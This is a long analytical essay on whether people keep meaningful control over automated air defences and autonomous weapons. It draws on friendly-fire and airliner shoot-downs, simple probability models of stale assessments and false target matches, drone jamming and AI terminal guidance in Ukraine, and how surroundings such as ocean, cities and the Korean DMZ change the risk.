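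U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident partly to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser Gettysburg, and poor cohesion across the group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships. Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that people at several levels could have prevented the accident. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. An official told The War Zone that the identification problem affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis.

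Neither news report gives the time the captain had before he fired. A few more seconds might not have helped, because he would still have had false information. The crew and their commanders had hours that evening to find out that the identification system was failing and that some jets were still in the air. Seconds did matter after the first launch, because the second jet was about a minute behind the first and a very quick cease-fire might have spared its crew the near miss.

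### Sorting the causes

The table separates five kinds of cause, though they often worked together.

| Shoot-down | Time to decide | What misled the crew | Classification error | Training and experience | Other aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | About 4 minutes | Reused track number | Crew took an airliner for a fighter | First combat for an Aegis cruiser | Airport shared by airliners and military aircraft |
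| Tornado | About 1 minute | Missile symbol and no identification reply | Software criteria too broad | Drills on generic threats, with little on false alarms | Return route within reach of Patriots |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | False missile track | Radar interference, or a jet taken for a missile | Emphasis on rote drills | Navy jets returning to their carrier |
| Ukraine 752 | About 10 seconds, according to Iran | Repeated warnings of cruise missiles | Operator took an airliner for a missile | Possibly an inexperienced crew | Civilian flights during a high alert |
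| F/A-18, 2024 | Unclear | Identification fault unknown to the watch | Crew took jets for missiles | Little practice with the group | Navy jets returning during an attack |

All five accidents began with a false identification, which also created the time pressure. The crews thought they had to act within seconds or minutes because they believed they were facing a missile or a hostile fighter. None of the aircraft was attacking, so the crews could safely have waited. Faster crews would have made the same mistake sooner, but better identification would have removed the deadline.

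Telling crews to trust the machine less would not have prevented every accident. It might have helped the battery that shot down the Tornado, which would have avoided its accident by doubting the symbol, but the Vincennes crew needed to believe the altitude on the display. Several crews lacked the independent evidence they needed to judge whether to trust the machine. The Tornado battery had poor communications, and the Tor-M1 operator could not reach his superiors. The crew of the Buk launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people, seems to have lacked such evidence too. Bode and Watts report that the launcher was operating without the separate command and radar vehicles that a Buk battery normally has.

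In the airliner cases, authorities could also have made the task easier by keeping civilian aircraft away. Enemy fire brought down more than ten Ukrainian military aircraft in the four weeks before the Malaysian airliner was shot down, but Ukraine kept the airspace open, and only one aircraft operator changed its routes. Closing airspace is costly, but it protects airliners even from a crew that misreads its screen. It would not have protected the three military jets, which had to fly near the air defences to return from their missions.

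### Has human control become meaningless?

Bode and Watts conclude from these accidents, and from their catalogue of 28 air-defence systems, that human control over some targeting decisions has become "meaningless". They argue that operators cannot deliberate properly because the systems are too fast, complex and demanding. They also argue that control has lost meaning over time, as each software update gave the machine a little more to do, leaving people with a role that is both minimal and "impossibly complex".

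They worry that armed forces have come to accept this role as normal without debating it. In their view, blaming an accident on human error helps to preserve the arrangement by drawing attention away from the system's design. They want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and can question the machine's choice. Operators should also be able to abort an attack.

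Hawley, who worked on the Patriot programme, reached similar conclusions. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about the risks of automated air defence. Twelve years later, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. In the meantime, the Army had reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

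After the accidents, a general asked Hawley how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect this of anyone. He places weapons like Patriot in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation.

By 2017, when he published his account, the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong. It had added oversight to the firing process and was teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. But it had not made the training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

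Hawley nevertheless supports a high degree of automation against large ballistic missile raids. He wants armed forces to learn through experience when to trust a system, and to train crews on difficult cases. Bode and Watts agree that training is necessary but say it is not enough. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who mostly watches a machine, which supports their view.

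A veto that an operator has only a few seconds to use can fairly be called "meaningless", but the word fits the Vincennes less well. Rogers had several minutes, the power to refuse and a display showing the correct altitude, and he made a real decision based on bad information. A law requiring only a human decision would have allowed that attack. The conditions Bode and Watts propose are more useful because they also cover what the person knows.

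The accidents provide weaker evidence that control has declined over time. They involve different weapons and crews in different conflicts, and nobody measured how much control earlier crews had. The claim of a decline is based mainly on the history of the technology. Operators may have lost influence over individual shots while the systems have become better at telling aircraft from missiles.

### The engagements that went right

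Inquiries rarely examine crews that correctly hold fire, so researchers cannot estimate from these accidents alone how often people fail.

Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 2003, and that crews did not fire at six others because of where they were going to land. Adding the two friendly aircraft to the nine missiles gives the 11 engagements that Hawley counts, of which 18 percent were mistakes. With so few cases, the underlying rate is very uncertain. If each engagement carried the same independent risk of a mistake, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent.

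The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the same record. It called Patriot a "substantial success", according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. But SpaceNews reports that the board also concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets.

The 18 percent figure is the share of Patriot launches that hit friendly aircraft. The risk to a friendly aircraft flying past a battery was far lower, because batteries did not fire at most passing aircraft. The figure also omits near misses. In March 2003 a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot bombed the radar in response. Hawley mentions reports of close calls in the 1991 war.

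The Houthis tried to attack US Navy forces in the Red Sea more than 200 times between October 2023 and the Gettysburg accident. Compared with that total, one destroyed jet and one near miss suggest that crews usually avoided hitting friendly aircraft, even under pressure. These figures do not give an error rate, because ships did not necessarily fire during every attack and may have fired several missiles during some.

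A count of mistaken shoot-downs also leaves out the people who die when a crew does not fire. In 1987 the captain of the Stark had an hour to judge the Iraqi jet, far longer than any of the crews that fired by mistake, and 37 people died because he decided to wait. Any assessment of a rule that makes crews slower to fire has to include those deaths as well as the 290 on the Iranian airliner shot down the following year.

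## Weapons that run for hours or days out of contact

The captain of the Stark could have changed his mind at any moment in the hour that his crew watched the Iraqi jet. A commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall may have spent days planning, but cannot change the decision after the launch, whatever new information arrives. According to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), autonomy puts more time and space between a person's decision to use force and its consequences, and the person understands less of what happens in between.

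### How an assessment ages

Suppose a commander checks an area, finds no civilians there, and launches a weapon that will search it. Civilians enter the area at an average rate of λ per hour, independently of one another. The chance that none has entered after *t* hours is:

**P = e^(−λt)**

If one civilian arrives every two hours on average, λ is 0.5 per hour. After 10 seconds, the chance that the assessment "no civilians present" is still true is about 99.9 percent. After 2.5 hours it is e^(−1.25), or about 29 percent, and after nine hours it is about 1 percent.

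The model assumes that the area was empty at launch, that the arrival rate stays constant, that people arrive separately, and that nobody leaves. In real places, all of these assumptions fail. A weapon launched at four in the morning may still be searching when people set off for work. If the same number of people travel in groups of four, a group arrives only every eight hours on average, and the chance that the area is still empty after 2.5 hours rises to 73 percent, but each arrival puts four people in the area at once.

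Accounting for departures makes the biggest difference. The 29 percent is the chance that the area has stayed empty the whole time, but a single strike endangers only the people present when it happens. If each visitor stays for exactly half an hour, the area is empty whenever nobody has arrived in the last half-hour, which has a probability of e^(−0.25), or 78 percent. Under this assumption, the chance that the area is empty stops falling after 30 minutes. By then the commander's check before launch gives no information about who is there, and only general knowledge of the area's traffic is useful.

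The model also helps to separate bad luck from poor judgement. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the philosopher Kate Devitt considers a child who walks into a building after someone has fired at it. According to Devitt, for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have accepted such a death as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired had acted on the best knowledge they had. That view is reasonable for a 10-second flight, since the chance that anyone arrives in the example is about 1 in 720. Over 2.5 hours the chance is 71 percent, and a commander who knows the area can hardly call the arrival unforeseeable.

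The International Committee of the Red Cross argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because no one can assess the attack after that. On this reading of the law, the commander must judge beforehand every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. Governments and lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins, but on any view, someone has to make the judgement while they can still act on it.

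Some parts of the assessment go out of date faster than others. An enemy warship or military radar will almost certainly still be a military objective in nine hours. A civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is a military objective only while they are using it. A soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound gains protection within seconds. The reasons for the attack may also no longer apply, for example if the enemy withdraws and destroying the target no longer brings any military advantage.

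### From minutes to decades

Air-to-air missiles are out of human control for only a short time. Cook gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American missile with a range of about 100 km. The pilot cannot call it back after firing, but it flies for several minutes at most. Although it is only semi-autonomous, it is beyond recall for much longer than the rounds from an autonomous Phalanx gun. Few civilians pass through any given piece of sky in that time, but an airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers 45 km in three minutes.

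The radar-hunting Harpy can spend up to 2.5 hours beyond human control, according to Cook, or up to nine hours, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on European and American security. The two figures may describe different versions of the weapon.

CEPA analyst Federico Borsari disputes the common description of the Harpy as fully autonomous. It cannot learn in flight or alter the area and radio frequencies its users set, so he considers its behaviour predictable, though he accepts that it could still cause collateral damage. He is right that users can predict the rule it will follow, but they cannot know when it will strike or who will be next to the radar. A radar on a truck may have moved into a village since the launch. The enemy also influences the timing, because the munition has nothing to attack until a radar crew switches on its transmitter.

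At sea, a weapon can be out of contact for months. A naval mine stays in place until a ship triggers it, but if its mooring breaks, it can drift out of the area its users chose. Cook also discusses the ACTUV, an uncrewed vessel that the US research agency DARPA planned for hunting submarines, reportedly for up to 90 days without human contact. DARPA built the prototype to follow submarines and did not arm it, so the 90-day figure suggests how long such a vessel might operate alone but isn't evidence that anyone has left an armed one unsupervised for that long.

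Cook suggests making such a vessel check in with an operator regularly. If it had to report every 24 hours and wait for permission to continue, the interval would fall from 90 days to one. But the operator also has to pay attention, and Devitt writes in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) that nobody can concentrate for weeks on a vessel crossing empty ocean at a few knots. Devitt proposes that the vessel's log should compress the uneventful hours and alert a person when something changes. The Bluebottle, an Australian surveillance boat, already works similarly, with remote operators taking over when it needs to avoid a collision. This saves the operator's attention for when it is needed, provided the software recognises those moments.

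Land mines have the longest interval. Cook calls it "virtually infinite", because a basic mine neither switches itself off nor reports to anyone. He attributes more than 23,000 deaths in Afghanistan since 1979 to the more than 600,000 mines that Soviet forces laid there. If a civilian comes near a particular mine once every ten years on average, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will have done so within thirty years.

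The table applies the model to these intervals. The last column shows the average gap between arrivals needed for a 90 percent chance that none had occurred, which is about nine and a half times the length of the interval.

| Weapon and interval | Chance of no arrival, at one every two hours | Average gap needed for a 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Air-to-air missile, 3 minutes | 97.5% | 28 minutes |
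| Harpy, 2.5 hours | 29% | 24 hours |
| Harpy, 9 hours | 1% | 3.6 days |
| Vessel that reports daily, 24 hours | Almost zero | 9.5 days |
| Vessel out of contact, 90 days | Almost zero | 2.3 years |
| Land mine, 30 years | Almost zero | 285 years |

A remote patch of deep ocean might meet the requirement for a day, but hardly anywhere that people live or travel could meet it for 90 days. Intervals this long are still unusual. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and armed forces use most of them where there are no civilians. Mines are the main exception.

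### How place cuts the link

A basic mine has no radio. Other weapons do, and whether an operator can use it depends largely on where the weapon is.

The curve of the Earth limits radio links just as it limits radar. An operator with an antenna on a 10-metre mast can keep a drone flying at 100 metres in line of sight out to about 54 km. But the drone has to descend to attack. If the target is 30 km away, the drone drops below the horizon at a height of about 17 metres, and the operator loses contact just before impact. Hills and buildings can cut the signal sooner. A second drone flying higher can relay the signal. However, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, warns that relays are not always available or reliable.

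A satellite link reaches beyond the horizon but adds delay. Some communications satellites orbit at about 35,800 km, so a picture takes about a quarter of a second to travel up and back down to the operator, and the operator's command takes another quarter. Satellites in low orbit add only a few milliseconds. A half-second delay makes it hard to steer a fast drone but hardly matters to someone who wants to cancel a nine-hour patrol. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds for some Ukrainian drone pilots. In that time a vehicle moving at 80 km an hour covers 44 to 67 metres, so the pilot is steering towards where the vehicle used to be.

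Contact is harder to maintain under water. Seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within a metre or so. Very low frequencies reach somewhat deeper but carry little data and need enormous transmitters. Sound travels much farther, but at about 1,500 metres a second, so an order takes 20 seconds to reach a vessel 30 km away. A vessel that replies may reveal its position. An uncrewed submarine usually has to surface or raise an antenna to communicate properly with its operators.

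An enemy can also jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming works best close to the target because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the operator is 10 km from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 250 metres from it, the jammer's signal at the drone is (10,000/250)², or 1,600, times as strong as the operator's. CSIS reports that Russian units use portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres to protect valuable equipment, and larger ones to cover whole areas. Long-range Ukrainian drones must cross a strip of jamming about 60 km wide along the border. Ukraine's own jammers also cut off Ukrainian drones.

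A jammer beside the target mainly drowns out the commands sent to the drone. The operator is farther from the jammer, so the drone's video may still get through. The operator could then watch a civilian walk up to the target and be unable to stop the attack.

### Machine vision in Ukraine

Jamming has made thousands of drones crash in Ukraine, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. One response is to let the drone fly the last stretch by itself. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and confirms it with a switch. Software on the drone then follows the target in the camera image and steers towards it, even if the signal is lost. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that does this for about $50 to $100.

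CSIS reports that the range at which these systems can recognise a target has grown from about 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. A drone flying at 100 km an hour covers 1 km in 36 seconds and 2 km in 72. If one civilian arrives every two hours on average, the chance that nobody has entered the area in that time is at least 99 percent. Outdated information is therefore a small problem for these drones. A bigger worry is that the software may switch from the pilot's chosen truck to a similar one beside it, when the pilot can no longer correct it.

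The best-known figures for their effectiveness also come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Units can then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a drone with a 15 percent chance of success needs about seven attempts on average and one with a 75 percent chance needs between one and two. But they come from interviews with soldiers and companies that sell the systems, not from trials in which the same pilots attacked the same targets with and without autonomous navigation.

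A Ukrainian official gave Reuters a higher starting point in 2024, saying that most units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 percent, as The Christian Science Monitor reports. The official predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80 percent. An experienced unit would thus gain much less than a new one, and part of the improvement CSIS describes may come from making up for unskilled pilots.

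Pilots' experience with the guidance varies. A pilot with the call sign Mex said in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) that without it he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. Another pilot, Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled vehicles on rough ground badly. The makers of VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, claim that it can strike targets moving at up to 80 km an hour. Bohdan and the makers could both be right, because a truck on a smooth road is easier to follow than one bouncing across a field.

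Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI features that year. Trench Art, a newsletter on military affairs, dates the first large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on small quadcopters and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. President Zelensky said in May 2026 that Ukraine had quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 km between February and April. That is an increase in the number of strikes, not the hit rate, and could partly reflect a larger supply of drones. Some of the longer-range drones are Hornets, an American design that can reportedly identify targets automatically, but Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cautions that it is very difficult to know exactly what the AI does.

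Russia is building similar weapons. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, went into serial production in May 2025, and its developers say it strikes on its own after an operator has chosen the target.

If the pilot chooses the target, the drone is semi-autonomous, and the unsupervised interval may last less than a minute. The interval could become much longer if the drone also finds the target. The Ukrainian company ZIR is working towards a drone that soldiers can send into a zone to find and attack targets without any communication. It would resemble a Harpy, except that its software looks for tanks, trucks and infantry, and a truck's status can change far more quickly than a radar's. A CSIS study covering events up to December 2024 found that people still made the decisions to attack. In Euromaidan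 Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard likewise describes "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and final guidance, rather than independent killer robots. That description is already out of date if drones like the Hornet do choose their own targets.

A weapon that flies for hours may still be under human control when it strikes. CSIS describes the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that attacks oil refineries more than 1,250 km away. At 200 km an hour, the flight takes over six hours. The drone flies parts of the route by itself, comparing camera images with stored maps, but an operator told CSIS that the final approach is mainly manual. Ukrainian officials would not say how the operator stays in contact. If the operator can see the refinery and turn the drone away at the end, the decision to strike may rest on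 information only seconds old.

### Drones on a cable

Both sides in Ukraine also use drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable as they fly. Commands and video travel through the cable, so radio jamming cannot interrupt them and the drone can drop below the radio horizon without losing contact. The signal delay is about a tenth of a millisecond over 20 km. The operator can watch until impact and, if there is time to react, steer away from someone who appears beside the target.

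The drone has to carry the spool of cable, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries, and it can fly only as far as the cable reaches. The cable can also snag on trees or break. Bohdan nonetheless told Euromaidan Press that he expected fibre-optic drones to become more common. Here jamming has led armies to buy a weapon that keeps an operator in control to the end, although jamming is often presented as a reason to remove people from the loop. A cable works for attacking a known target within its reach, but a munition that patrols for nine hours could not drag one behind it.

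### When the link drops

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do if it loses contact. Each option has a cost.

| Response | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Abort and crash | Loses the drone and the attack | Depends on where it comes down |
| Return | Loses the attack, and may lead the enemy to the launch site | Low if it gets back |
| Fly on without attacking until contact returns | Uses fuel and exposes the drone to fire | Low, unless it crashes in a populated place |
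| Continue to a target that a person chose | Little, unless the target has moved | Grows with the time since the choice |
| Continue searching for targets | Least, as long as it finds the right ones | Highest, because nobody can check or stop a strike |
| Self-destruct | Loses the weapon and the attack | Blast and debris, and a live weapon if the mechanism fails |
| Switch itself off | Loses the attack, and the enemy may capture it | Explosives remain where someone may find them |

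Aborting when contact is lost is the most cautious response in many situations, but it lets an enemy defeat a drone just by jamming it. This matters little where links rarely fail. Near the front in Ukraine, where jamming is constant, aborting could stop most attacks on protected equipment. If the drone continues instead, the attack can go ahead, but enemy jamming can prevent the operator from calling it off.

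To return, the drone has to know where it is, and jammers often block satellite navigation too. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone from the Estonian company KrattWorks that compares the ground below with stored satellite images, so it can fly home or carry on through the jamming until satellite navigation works again.

The VGI-9 drone has a "cruise control" mode that makes it fairly safe to keep flying without contact. Once the operator switches it on, the drone holds its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming, and it does not attack during this time. The pilot chooses a target only after regaining contact, so losing the signal delays the decision, but the pilot still makes it.

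The timing of the loss therefore matters a great deal. If a pilot has chosen a tank and the signal fails 20 seconds before impact, the decision is still recent, and turning away could send an armed drone somewhere less predictable. If the signal fails before anyone has chosen a target, there is no decision to carry out. Devitt imagines a drone that normally needs its own camera, outside intelligence and a human operator to confirm a target. If it loses contact and has only the camera, it may no longer have enough information to justify an attack and may have to withdraw. A designer could program the drone to finish an attack that a person has recently approved but not to begin a new one.

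Mechanisms that destroy a weapon or switch it off matter most when the weapon may stay in place after its users have lost contact or left. International rules from 1907 already required some naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The ICRC wants any autonomous weapon that a person cannot supervise and deactivate to destroy or neutralise itself, with a separate backup that eventually disables it. A battery that runs flat can serve as the backup. If the first mechanism fails in 5 percent of 10,000 weapons, 500 stay live, but a backup that independently fails in 1 percent of those would reduce the number to five.

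Neither mechanism helps a civilian who arrives while the weapon is still active. The duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch, and the ICRC argues that instructions given beforehand are not a sufficient precaution on their own. Attackers also cannot excuse themselves by saying that the weapon they chose left no chance to intervene. The law may require them to choose a weapon that lets a person stop the attack, if using one is feasible. On that reading, a commander who has a fibre-optic drone within reach of the target would need a good reason to send a drone that nobody can call off.

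## How the surroundings change the task

A weapon that nobody can call off can be a serious danger above a busy road, but it is much less dangerous if its search area contains only the enemy. Some of the difference that the surroundings make can be calculated.

### Counting false matches

Suppose a loitering munition flies at a speed *u* for a time *t*, and its sensor covers a strip of width *w*. It searches an area of w × u × t. If each square kilometre contains *D* objects that resemble the target, and the munition mistakes each one for the target with probability *p*, the expected number of false matches is:

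**N = D × w × u × t × p**

As an illustration, take a strip 1 km wide, a speed of 180 km an hour and a flight of 2.5 hours, which together cover 450 square kilometres. Let the munition misidentify one look-alike in a thousand. Over open ocean with one look-alike per 1,000 square kilometres, the result is:

0.001 × 450 × 0.001 = 0.00045

On busy land with ten look-alikes per square kilometre, it is:

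10 × 450 × 0.001 = 4.5

The second figure is 10,000 times the first only because there are more look-alikes. To make the munition as safe over busy land as it is over the ocean, engineers would have to cut its error rate from one in a thousand to one in ten million.

A single-use munition destroys itself in its first attack, so it can make at most one mistaken strike, not 4.5. If the look-alikes are scattered at random and no real target is present, the chance that it strikes one of them is 1 − e^(−N). *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) used this approach to estimate how well such munitions would work for the US Air Force. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) also gives the chance of a wrong strike when one real target is somewhere in the area. The table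 applies the formulas from these papers to the example, assuming that the munition recognises the real target 90 percent of the times it passes over it.

| | Open ocean | Busy land |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false matches, N | 0.00045 | 4.5 |
| No real target: chance of a wrong strike | 0.045% | 98.9% |
| One real target: chance of hitting it | 90% | 20% |
| One real target: chance of a wrong strike | 0.025% | 80% |

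On busy land the munition usually attacks something else before it reaches the target. Commanders therefore have both a military and a humanitarian reason to avoid such places. According to Jacques, earlier analyses found that the rate of false attacks was the most important factor in these munitions' success.

Designers can make the munition more cautious, but it will then miss more real targets. In one example from Kish and colleagues, a munition passes about 25 look-alikes. The setting that gives it the best chance of hitting the target, 53.5 percent, also gives a 31.8 percent chance of attacking the wrong object. Limiting that risk to 20 percent lowers the chance of hitting the target only to 48.3 percent. This seems worthwhile, though a 20 percent risk would still be far too high near civilians.

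Commanders can also reduce the area in which the munition may strike. On the busy land in the example, a limit of 10 square kilometres cuts the chance of a wrong strike to about 10 percent, and a limit of 1 square kilometre cuts it to 1 percent. Over the ocean, the munition could search 10,000 square kilometres at the same 1 percent risk. A uniform limit of 100 square kilometres would be needlessly strict at sea but would allow a 63 percent chance of a wrong strike on busy land.

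These figures assume that the munition classifies each object only once. In 2.5 hours it could pass over a 10-square-kilometre area 45 times. If every pass were a new chance to make a mistake, N would return to 4.5. Jacques expects munitions that follow the same path in the same direction to classify an object in much the same way, so the real figure is probably lower. But a munition may classify the same object differently from a new angle, and traffic brings new vehicles into the area. A limit on area therefore works much better when combined with a limit on time.

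D also depends on where the munition searches. A region of 1,000 square kilometres with 100 trucks averages 0.1 trucks per square kilometre. If all the trucks are on one road and the munition searches only the 10 square kilometres along it, the density there is 10 per square kilometre. Military vehicles use roads too, so a munition will often search the places where civilian traffic is heaviest.

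The chance of a mistake, p, depends on the target as well as the sensor. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one triggered by utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians may be fleeing in similar trucks. For those trucks, p could be close to 1, and a better camera would do little to help, because the sensor has already recognised the truck correctly and the difference is who is inside.

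### From open ocean to city

Besides the risk of false matches, a weapon can hit the right target and also kill people beside it, or miss and hit something else. The table compares six kinds of surroundings in general terms, and any particular place may differ.

| Surroundings | Look-alikes | Civilians | What sensors can see | Where missed rounds and debris fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | Few | Crews of occasional merchant and fishing ships | Ships show up well as far as the horizon, though waves can hide small boats | Almost always water |
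| Coastal shipping lanes | Many ships and small boats | Crews, ferry passengers, people on shore | Islands and the coast clutter the radar picture | Water, other ships or the shore |
| Shared airspace | Airliners and friendly aircraft | Sometimes hundreds in one aircraft | Height and speed at long range, but not intentions | Whatever lies below |
| Desert | Few away from roads | Scattered, with more along roads and near water | Long views, except in dust or heat haze | Mostly empty ground |
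| Front-line countryside | Wrecks, farm vehicles, trucks that both soldiers and civilians use | Residents who stayed, farmers, people fleeing | Trees, smoke and camouflage hide much | Fields, roads and houses |
| City | Very many | Almost everywhere, often indoors | Buildings block the view and hide the people inside | Homes, streets, power and water systems |

A warship carries the same weapons into different surroundings. The Vincennes had the same Aegis system in the Strait of Hormuz, with airliners taking off nearby, as it would have had in mid-ocean. Crews may need to change their settings as they approach a coast, because a mode that is reasonable in open ocean could be reckless a few hours later near civilian traffic.

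A radar can follow an airliner for hundreds of kilometres and measure its speed accurately, yet the operator may not know that it is an airliner. In a city, a camera above a street can produce a sharp picture of a military truck without showing the family on the other side of a wall. The damage can also extend well beyond the blast, since a strike that cuts a power line may stop the pumps that supply water to a whole district.

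Boulanin and colleagues suggest judging surroundings by how well users can predict, observe and control them, and by how much an enemy can interfere. The less users can do these things, the more they have to rely on limits built into the weapon and on people who supervise it. Supervision is often hardest where it is most needed, because buildings and jamming can cut the link to the weapon.

### Phalanx at sea and on land

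The Phalanx gun entered service on US warships in 1980, and the US Army later adopted a version for land. Both versions use the same basic gun, so comparing them shows what the surroundings alone can change.

At sea the gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, and its designers spread the shots to compensate for errors in aim, according to the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001). Even a successful burst therefore includes rounds that miss. The naval rounds are metal penetrators with no explosive. One type is effective to about 1,490 metres but can travel 5,500 metres if the gun fires at 45 degrees, according to NavWeaps, a reference website on naval weapons.

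A missed round could thus land anywhere within about 5.5 km, a circle of 95 square kilometres. If there is one other ship for every 1,000 square kilometres of ocean, there is about a 9 percent chance that one is inside the circle, and a much smaller chance that a round hits it. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, 475,000 people live inside the same circle. Only some of them would be under the line of fire, but the crew could hardly check that the area was clear.

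The Army's first two systems arrived in Iraq in May 2005 to protect bases from rockets and mortar bombs. Raytheon, which makes the gun, acknowledged in a 2007 presentation that the standard naval ammunition "could be lethal" in this role. The land version therefore fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves about 2,300 metres from the gun if they hit nothing. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* explains that falling bullets could otherwise kill people on the base or in populated areas nearby.

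Raytheon, the manufacturer, claimed that the new ammunition "eliminates collateral damage", which is almost certainly too strong. The rounds must be safer than solid metal ones, but their fragments still fall, and no fuze works every time. If 1 percent of a 500-round burst failed to self-destruct, five explosive rounds would reach the ground. Pieces of the mortar bomb also fall, perhaps with part of the explosive intact.

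Besides changing the ammunition, the Army connected the gun to additional radars that track mortar bombs, according to Gizmodo, and to strobe lights that warn people to take cover, according to NavWeaps. The lights help soldiers who know what they mean, but a family living beyond the fence may not see them or have anywhere to shelter.

The operator can stop the gun both at sea and on land. Over empty water, the operator needs almost no other control. On land, someone also has to know who lives under the line of fire and whether a helicopter is in it, and an incoming mortar bomb leaves at most about 16 seconds to find out. Planners therefore have to settle most of these questions when they choose where to put the gun, which directions it may fire in and what ammunition it uses.

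If the gun were switched off, the mortar bomb would land on the base. Firing it mainly protects the soldiers inside the fence, while some of the risk from falling fragments passes to residents outside. A warship in open water usually has no residents nearby to put at risk, but its crew may still mistake a fishing boat for an attacker.

### Keeping people out

If an area is too crowded for a weapon, the weapon's users can try to clear it. Boulanin and colleagues treat this as a separate form of human control, alongside limits on the weapon and human supervision. At sea and in the air, armed forces can declare an exclusion zone and tell civilian ships and aircraft to stay away. On land they can put up barriers and signs or broadcast spoken warnings.

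An exclusion zone takes time to work. A merchant ship in the middle of a zone with a 50 km radius needs nearly two hours to leave at 15 knots. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second gets from the edge to the centre in 200 seconds, so air traffic controllers need to route it around the zone well before it gets there. A city may take days to evacuate, and some people will be too ill or too poor to leave, or will have nowhere else to live.

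If declaring a zone makes 99 percent of the look-alikes leave the busy area in the example, N falls from 4.5 to 0.045 and the formula gives a 4.4 percent chance of a wrong strike, down from 98.9 percent. But anything that remains may now seem more suspicious, as the silent airliner did to the crew of the Vincennes. A warning can therefore increase the risk of a mistaken strike on someone who never heard it. Civilians who hear a warning and stay are still civilians, so declaring a zone does not entitle anyone to attack everything inside it.

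Barriers around minefields have to last for years. Armies put up fences and signs to keep people out, but Boulanin and colleagues conclude that these measures proved ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians, and many states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Without maintenance, signs fade and posts fall down. Floods can also carry mines beyond the marked area, and people who return after a war may enter it because they need food or firewood, even when they know it is dangerous.

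The demilitarized zone between North and South Korea is probably the best-known attempt to keep people out of a strip of land. It is about 250 km long and 4 km wide, with fences, mines and armed guards. Almost nobody enters by accident from outside, which makes it one of the easier places on land to watch with an automatic weapon. South Korean companies have built sentry guns that can detect and track a person. But the zone contains two villages, soldiers patrol it, and North Koreans occasionally cross it to defect.

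The boundary inside the zone can also be hard to see. In June 2024 North Korean soldiers crossed the line down its middle, and South Korean troops fired warning shots. The soldiers went back, and South Korea's military judged that they had probably strayed across in thick undergrowth. A weapon programmed to shoot anyone who crossed the line would have killed them, and the deaths could have started a wider fight. Such a weapon might also kill a defector with raised hands, because a sensor may not distinguish someone surrendering from someone about to raise a rifle.

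Boulanin and colleagues report that sentry guns, once they detect a target, pass control to a person who decides whether to fire. Armed forces have therefore kept a human decision even in areas from which they have excluded almost everyone. They have more time for that decision than a ship's crew would, since a person takes most of an hour to walk across a 4 km strip.

### Where armed forces use autonomous weapons now

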